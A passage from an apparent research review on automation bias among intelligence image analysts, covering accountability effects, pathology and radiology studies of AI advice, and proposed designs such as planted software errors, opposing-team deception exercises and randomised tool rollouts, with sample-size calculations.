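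The pattern changed when participants learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This information increased reliance on the human in both situations, but among people reporting a value it increased reliance on the algorithm much less. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that the pressure to justify a figure made people notice that the algorithm could be wrong. Accountable analysts might therefore be warier of their agency's software if the agency publishes its error rate than if it doesn't.

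The two situations differ in more than accountability, since a loan applicant also benefits from a high valuation. The experiment did not measure whether people followed bad advice, so relying more on the algorithm may not have been over-reliance.

Aghazadeh and colleagues, however, cite a study by Commerford and colleagues in which practising auditors who had heard about specialists' errors discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human specialist. This is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. Aghazadeh and colleagues also cite work by Koonce and colleagues, who found that auditors facing review gave more thorough justifications than auditors not facing review. A thorough justification can be a sign of careful checking, but the auditor may also have written it to defend a conclusion they had already accepted.

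### Consequences that come years later, or never

No laboratory has reproduced the timing of an analyst's accountability. A participant in an experiment expects to explain herself within the hour. An analyst may face an inquiry five years later, after the software has changed and she has moved to another post, or she may never face one, because nobody learns whether the launcher existed.

Wilkins writes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half heard that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but those who expected an interview did not rate themselves significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins's conclusion that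 accountability can work without an authority figure in the room is therefore tentative. The second group may also have tried less hard because they thought nobody was recording their results.

A single session cannot capture how accountability affects what people learn from their errors over a long career. In flight-simulator experiments, novice pilots who were accountable to superiors in an organisation learned less from a close call and were less likely to think about how they could have acted differently. Reports by experienced pilots of real incidents showed a similar pattern. An analyst who discovers by chance that she nearly passed on a false mark might likewise learn less from it. If she fears for her career, she may also keep the error to herself, and her colleagues will go on trusting the software in the same situation.

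When no one finds out whether an analyst's judgement was correct, her supervisor has to assess her on other things, such as how well she argued, whether she met her deadlines and how often she disagreed with the software. If he treats disagreement as a sign of error, he is judging her work against the software's output, and he can penalise her for disagreeing even when she was right.

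## Study designs that would test analysts directly

No experiment described so far has measured how often serving intelligence analysts accept a machine's errors. Setter and colleagues' study of Israeli image analysts came closest, but its published results do not separate marked objects from unmarked ones. Researchers in hospitals and airports have already developed most of the methods needed to measure this.

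Researchers could test analysts directly by giving them and students the same task, planting software errors in routine work, letting an opposing team choose the deception, or introducing a new tool to units in random order.

### What to measure

Whichever design they choose, researchers should record six things:

| Measurement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The analyst's judgement before she sees the advice | Whether wrong advice changed a correct answer |
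| Performance on equivalent cases without the aid | How many of the errors would have happened anyway |
| Commission and omission errors, counted separately | Whether a remedy for one leaves the other unchanged |
| Correct advice that she rejects | Whether she avoids bad advice only by ignoring all advice |
| What she opens, and for how long | Whether she skipped a check or made it and missed the error |
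| Errors that remain after review | What reaches the people who act on the report |

Asking for a judgement first makes the analyst look at the picture, so researchers should do this in only a random half of the cases. In the other half, the software's marks would appear as soon as the picture opened, as they would at work.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a first judgement to separate automation bias from ordinary error. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures of tissue. The participants worked alone in the first round and saw an AI's estimates in the second, two weeks later. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

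In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, participants moved across the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation-bias rate of about 7 per cent. Unlike a simple count of errors, this rate excludes mistakes participants had already made alone. However, it understates how often people gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right.

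The study also had no second unaided round. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary a lot, and someone who says 27 per cent one week might say 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice. If 20 of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway, the AI would account for only 18.

The same gap affects the study's evidence on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate 0.55. But the AI's figure is also a clue to the true percentage, so it would help predict a careful second reading even by someone who had never seen it. A study of analysts could solve both problems by randomly choosing some pictures for a second reading without the software.

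### Varying the advice and the other evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) is a good model for testing professionals who have more than one source. In the study, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the addition of an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The software recorded how long they took and where they clicked.

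In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. They had apparently forgotten the earlier advice, so the repeated readings were a fair comparison. The order of the conditions also varied, whereas Rosbach and colleagues always put the aided round second, so practice could have improved its results.

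The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions had almost no effect on their average performance because the predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists did better with high-confidence predictions that a disease was absent, and worse with uncertain predictions. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

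To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the AI's evidence with her own:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before advice)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean that b is greater than d. Their definition describes how much weight people give the machine, not whether they check it. On average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

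An image analyst could make the second mistake too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks an object is 80 per cent likely to be a launcher (odds of 4 to 1), and the software then marks it. If a mark is normally four times as likely on a launcher as on anything else, she might raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if she and the software are both responding to the same long shadow, the mark might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. A study that recorded only "launcher" or "no launcher" would miss this error, so researchers should also ask analysts for probabilities.

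In an intelligence version of the experiment, a satellite picture would replace the X-ray, and intercepts and earlier reports would replace the clinical history. Comparing the four conditions would show whether other sources help analysts reject the software's mistakes.

### The same task for students and serving analysts

The most direct test of the training view would give students, newly recruited analysts and experienced analysts the same pictures with the same planted errors. An agency has already selected its recruits but has not yet trained them, so comparing recruits with students would show the effect of selection, and comparing them with experienced analysts would show most of the effect of training and experience.

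Experience may affect how much people rely on AI. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience. But only two of the 28 participants had worked in the field for less than five years, so we can infer little about novices from this result.

Setter and colleagues' task would be a good starting point. They built their scenes from a database of radar pictures that other researchers can use. Each scene contained 10 to 18 objects, so a block of twelve scenes required about 170 decisions. If the software were wrong about 6 per cent of the objects, one block would include about ten trials with wrong advice. Researchers would need to record whether each object that an analyst selected or passed over had a mark. Mirror-image scenes without marks would provide the unaided comparison.

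Some participants should receive the same advice attributed to a colleague, to show whether analysts' caution is specific to machines. The West Point cadets were about as reluctant to follow a human adviser as an algorithm.

It is hard to find a task that is fair to both students and analysts. If students can learn it in ten minutes, it makes little use of an analyst's knowledge. If it requires years of experience with one country's air force, the students will guess, and someone guessing has good reason to follow the software. Researchers could use one task of each kind and compare how often people abandon correct answers. Even then, the experiment could not show how analysts behave after six months with a tool, or when a supervisor will read their work.

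### How many analysts a study needs

Kahn and colleagues' adjusted rates for switching to an algorithm's wrong answer were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets. Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of the same size between students and analysts. The number of independent wrong-advice trials they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

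where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.182 and 0.083, n is 7.84 × 0.225 / 0.0098, or about 180.

Ten trials from one analyst provide less information than single trials from ten analysts, because someone who accepts one wrong mark is more likely to accept the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of trials by a design effect:

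design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong-advice trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. If ρ is 0.2 and each person completes ten of these trials, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The study then needs 180 × 2.8 = 504 trials, or 51 people, in each group.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | Design effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
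| 1 | 1.0 | 180 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 51 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 39 |

Going from one trial per person to ten reduces the required sample by 129 people per group, but going from ten to fifty reduces it by only another twelve. The study will need at least 36 people per group however many trials each person completes. These figures also assume that the correlation is 0.2. If it were 0.4, a study with ten trials per person would need 83 people per group, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

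Fifty-one analysts is more than four times the number in Setter and colleagues' experiment, but a large agency, or several agencies working together, might be able to recruit that many. To detect a smaller difference, such as one between true rates of 12 and 8.3 per cent, the study would need about 290 people per group. If a study with 51 per group found no difference, that would not prove that the groups were equal. If both groups accepted about 13 per cent of the wrong advice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 7 percentage points in either direction.

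Comparing analysts' aided and unaided work usually takes fewer people than comparing analysts with students, because each analyst can do both and be compared with herself. An agency that can spare only twenty analysts should probably measure how much the software changes their errors and leave the comparison with students to a larger study.

### Planted errors in routine work

An agency could also seed analysts' ordinary work with known software errors and count how many the analysts catch. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer presses a button to report it. The officer gets immediate feedback. If the item was projected, the officer examines the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. Regulations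 in many countries require the method, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), tested how many projected items it takes to measure one officer's performance reliably. They analysed about 1.2 million items that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The system added an item to about 2.9 per cent of bags. Reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance, reached 0.7 after about 100 items, provided the items were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them.

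Buser and colleagues also found that reliability rose with the number of items as a standard formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

where r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many items. By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 items and 0.9 would take about 390. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person.

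An intelligence agency could measure a group of analysts much sooner than it could assess any one of them. If, for illustration, it planted an error in one picture out of 100 and each analyst examined 50 pictures a day, each would see about ten planted errors in 20 working days. That would be enough for a reasonable estimate across 51 people. One analyst would need 200 working days to see 100 planted errors.

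Threat image projection would need some changes before it could measure automation bias. It tests whether an officer notices a threat, not whether she accepts a machine's wrong advice, and the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not detect explosives automatically. An intelligence agency would have to plant errors in the software's output. To test for commission errors, it could add a false mark to an empty clearing. To test for omission errors, it could remove a correct mark from a picture that contains a confirmed launcher. It would also hide all the marks on some equivalent pictures to find out how many launchers analysts miss without the software.

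Planting these errors may be easier than projecting threats into bags. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, officers thought that about a third of the projected images in cabin baggage looked unrealistic. A false mark leaves the satellite picture unchanged, so it only has to resemble the software's usual mistakes, and the agency could reuse real ones from the software's records. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large library of test items that represents what officers are supposed to find. The agency should likewise plant a large and representative set of errors, because planting only obvious ones would make its analysts look more careful than they are.

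The airport's records also include only hits and misses, so an officer who reported every bag would get a perfect score. Similarly, an analyst who deleted every mark would catch every false mark, so the agency should also count the correct marks that analysts delete.

### Keeping planted errors rare and safe

Frequent planted errors make people more alert. Airports want this effect, because people often miss rare targets and real bombs are extremely rare. But it would distort an agency's measurement of ordinary behaviour. A low rate of planted errors can avoid this, since no radiologist in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing the added mammograms. The agency could also randomly assign units to have errors planted in either one picture in 50 or one in 200. If the first group catches a larger share of its errors, the test is probably making analysts more alert, and the second group's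 figure is a better guide to normal work.

Punishing analysts who miss planted errors would distort the results further. The European Union requires extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers based on their scores. Analysts treated the same way might learn to spot the tests instead of checking the software. An agency that wants an accurate estimate should collect results for groups and withhold individual scores from supervisors.

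A planted error could also reach someone who acts on it. For example, removing a mark from a current picture might lead an analyst to miss a real launcher. The agency can reduce this risk by using old pictures whose contents other analysts have confirmed, and by never planting errors in urgent work. One officer outside the unit should keep a list of every planted error, and the publishing system should block any report that cites an item on the list.

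Telling the analyst immediately, as airports do, is safest, but it prevents the agency from measuring what share of accepted errors reviewers miss. To measure that, the agency has to leave an error in the draft until the reviewer has finished. It could do this with practice reports on past events, which go through the normal reviewers but are never sent outside the agency. The reviewers would probably need to believe the reports were real until the exercise ended, so the agency should tell all staff beforehand that such tests take place, but not when.

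Seeded errors would test how analysts handle the mistakes that an agency already knows its software makes, but not mistakes that an opponent has designed. The method also doesn't suit questions without a known answer.

### Exercises against an opposing team

Airports also run covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on projected items with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests and found that the scores predicted who would catch the real items. The earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

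The equivalent for intelligence is an exercise in which an opposing team tries to deceive both the software and the analysts. The team might include camouflage specialists and engineers who understand the detection system. It would build decoys and hide vehicles at some sites on a training range and leave other sites alone. Satellites or aircraft would then photograph all the sites, and analysts would be randomly assigned to work with or without the software.

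Researchers should also give analysts a set of the software's ordinary errors, to find out how much harder the team's errors are to catch. The exercise would also show how often the team can fool the software, which experiments with prearranged errors cannot show.

A study could vary when analysts first see a deception, to test whether a long run of accurate output makes them easier to deceive. An opponent who saves a method of deception for a crisis would hope that it does. Half of the analysts could see the first deception in the first week and the other half after two months of correct output. If the second group checked the output less and missed the deception more often, that would be good evidence that a long run of accurate output makes analysts easier to deceive.

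Analysts in such an exercise will expect tricks, so some of the untouched sites, such as a farm with long sheds and fresh tracks, should look odd for innocent reasons. An analyst who rejects everything will then get a poor score.

The number of deceptions limits the conclusions more than the number of analysts does. If a hundred analysts examine six deceptions, researchers learn a lot about those six but little about deception in general. Even if all six fooled the software, the team's true success rate could be as low as about 61 per cent, because a team with that rate would still succeed six times out of six about 5 per cent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes the six are a random sample of the deceptions the team could produce. A foreign government might have more money and patience than the team, or know much less about the software, so the results would show what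 a capable opponent can achieve without predicting what a particular government will do.

### Introducing a tool to units in random order

Agencies seldom give a new tool to everyone on the same day. If an agency chose the order at random, researchers could use the rollout as an experiment, comparing errors in units that had the tool with errors in units still waiting for it. For example, if two of twelve units received the tool each month, six would have it and six would not at the end of the third month.

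The study has to compare units with and without the tool in the same month. Suppose that every unit's miss rate for launchers falls from 10 per cent in January to 8 per cent in June because a new satellite produces sharper pictures (invented numbers). Comparing each unit before and after it received the tool would make the tool appear to have caused that improvement.

This design measures the tool's effect under an agency's real deadlines, procedures and review. It is therefore the best test of the organisation view, and the best guide for an agency deciding whether to keep the tool. If finished reports contain fewer errors, the tool's benefits outweigh any automation bias. To learn how much bias there was, the agency would also have to plant errors.

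Researchers also need a way to decide which reports are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. They asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case, and counted a condition as present if the specialists' probability estimates averaged above 50 per cent. The main results held when they set the standard in other ways. An agency could ask a panel of senior analysts to judge a sample of past questions with all the original material but without the tool's output. However, a good deception might fool the panel as well.

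Twelve units is also a small sample, even if they employ a thousand analysts, because analysts in the same unit share managers and habits. Units still waiting for the tool may read reports from units that have it. If the supplier updates the software in the fourth month, later units will be testing a different product.

The agency would have to plan such a trial before distributing the tool, because it cannot randomise the order afterwards. A good place to start would be a research programme that develops software for analysts, such as REASON, a US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) programme to build software that suggests improvements to the evidence and reasoning in draft reports.

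### Secrecy and people who know about the test

Analysts may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. A study can check for this by including old cases and comparing the analysts' results with the original work. Agarwal and colleagues did this with radiologists, who knew that the patients were past cases. The participants' accuracy was not discernibly different from that of the hospital radiologists who had first diagnosed the same patients. This suggests that the participants made a normal effort, but the original radiologists had not used the AI, so the comparison does not show that people check an AI's advice as carefully in an experiment as at work.

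An agency may also want to classify the results, especially if they reveal which objects its software misses. It could still publish the error rates, number of participants and confidence intervals without naming the software or showing any pictures. Before the study begins, it should commit to publishing these figures, because if agencies published only the studies in which their analysts did well, readers would be misled even if every published figure were correct. Agarwal and colleagues publicly registered their experiment and analysis plans, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results.

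### What several imperfect studies can show together

Each of these designs leaves something out, but together they can test whether an effect has the same direction under different conditions. Egami and Hartman propose a sign-generalization test, which estimates how many variations of the people, treatments, outcomes and settings show the effect in the predicted direction.

Suppose that four studies each test whether software makes people miss more of the targets it fails to mark. Each study produces a one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if the software did not increase misses. The researchers put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest. To test whether the effect has the predicted direction in at least r of the K studies, they multiply the r-th p-value by K − r + 1. With invented p-values, the test would look like this:

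| Claim | p-value in order | Multiplied by | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction in at least one study | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| In at least two | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| In at least three | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 |
| In all four | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

At the 5 per cent level, there is evidence that the software increases misses in at least three of the four studies. The fourth study may have been too small to detect the effect, so it does not show that the effect is absent or reversed there.

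If the studies are independent, researchers can combine weak results using a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Four studies with p-values of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 would all miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. Combining the three largest p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.03, which is evidence that the effect has the predicted direction in at least two of the four studies. The method is useful when each agency can spare only a few analysts.

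The variations also have to cover the conditions that matter. Four studies of image analysts with plenty of time would provide little evidence about all-source analysts in a crisis, however small the p-values. At least one study should include a deadline, at least one should include an opponent who chooses the errors, and at least one should include a reviewer.

The studies must also measure the same thing. Slough and Tyson, in *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* (2024), warn that repeating a study can mislead researchers about external validity unless both studies have essentially the same design. For example, one study might compare analysts with and without software, while another compares analysts using good and bad software. Both could find more errors in the first group, but the agreement would mean little because the studies made different comparisons. Agencies that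 plan to combine their results should agree beforehand on what counts as a wrong-advice trial, how to measure unaided performance and which errors to count.
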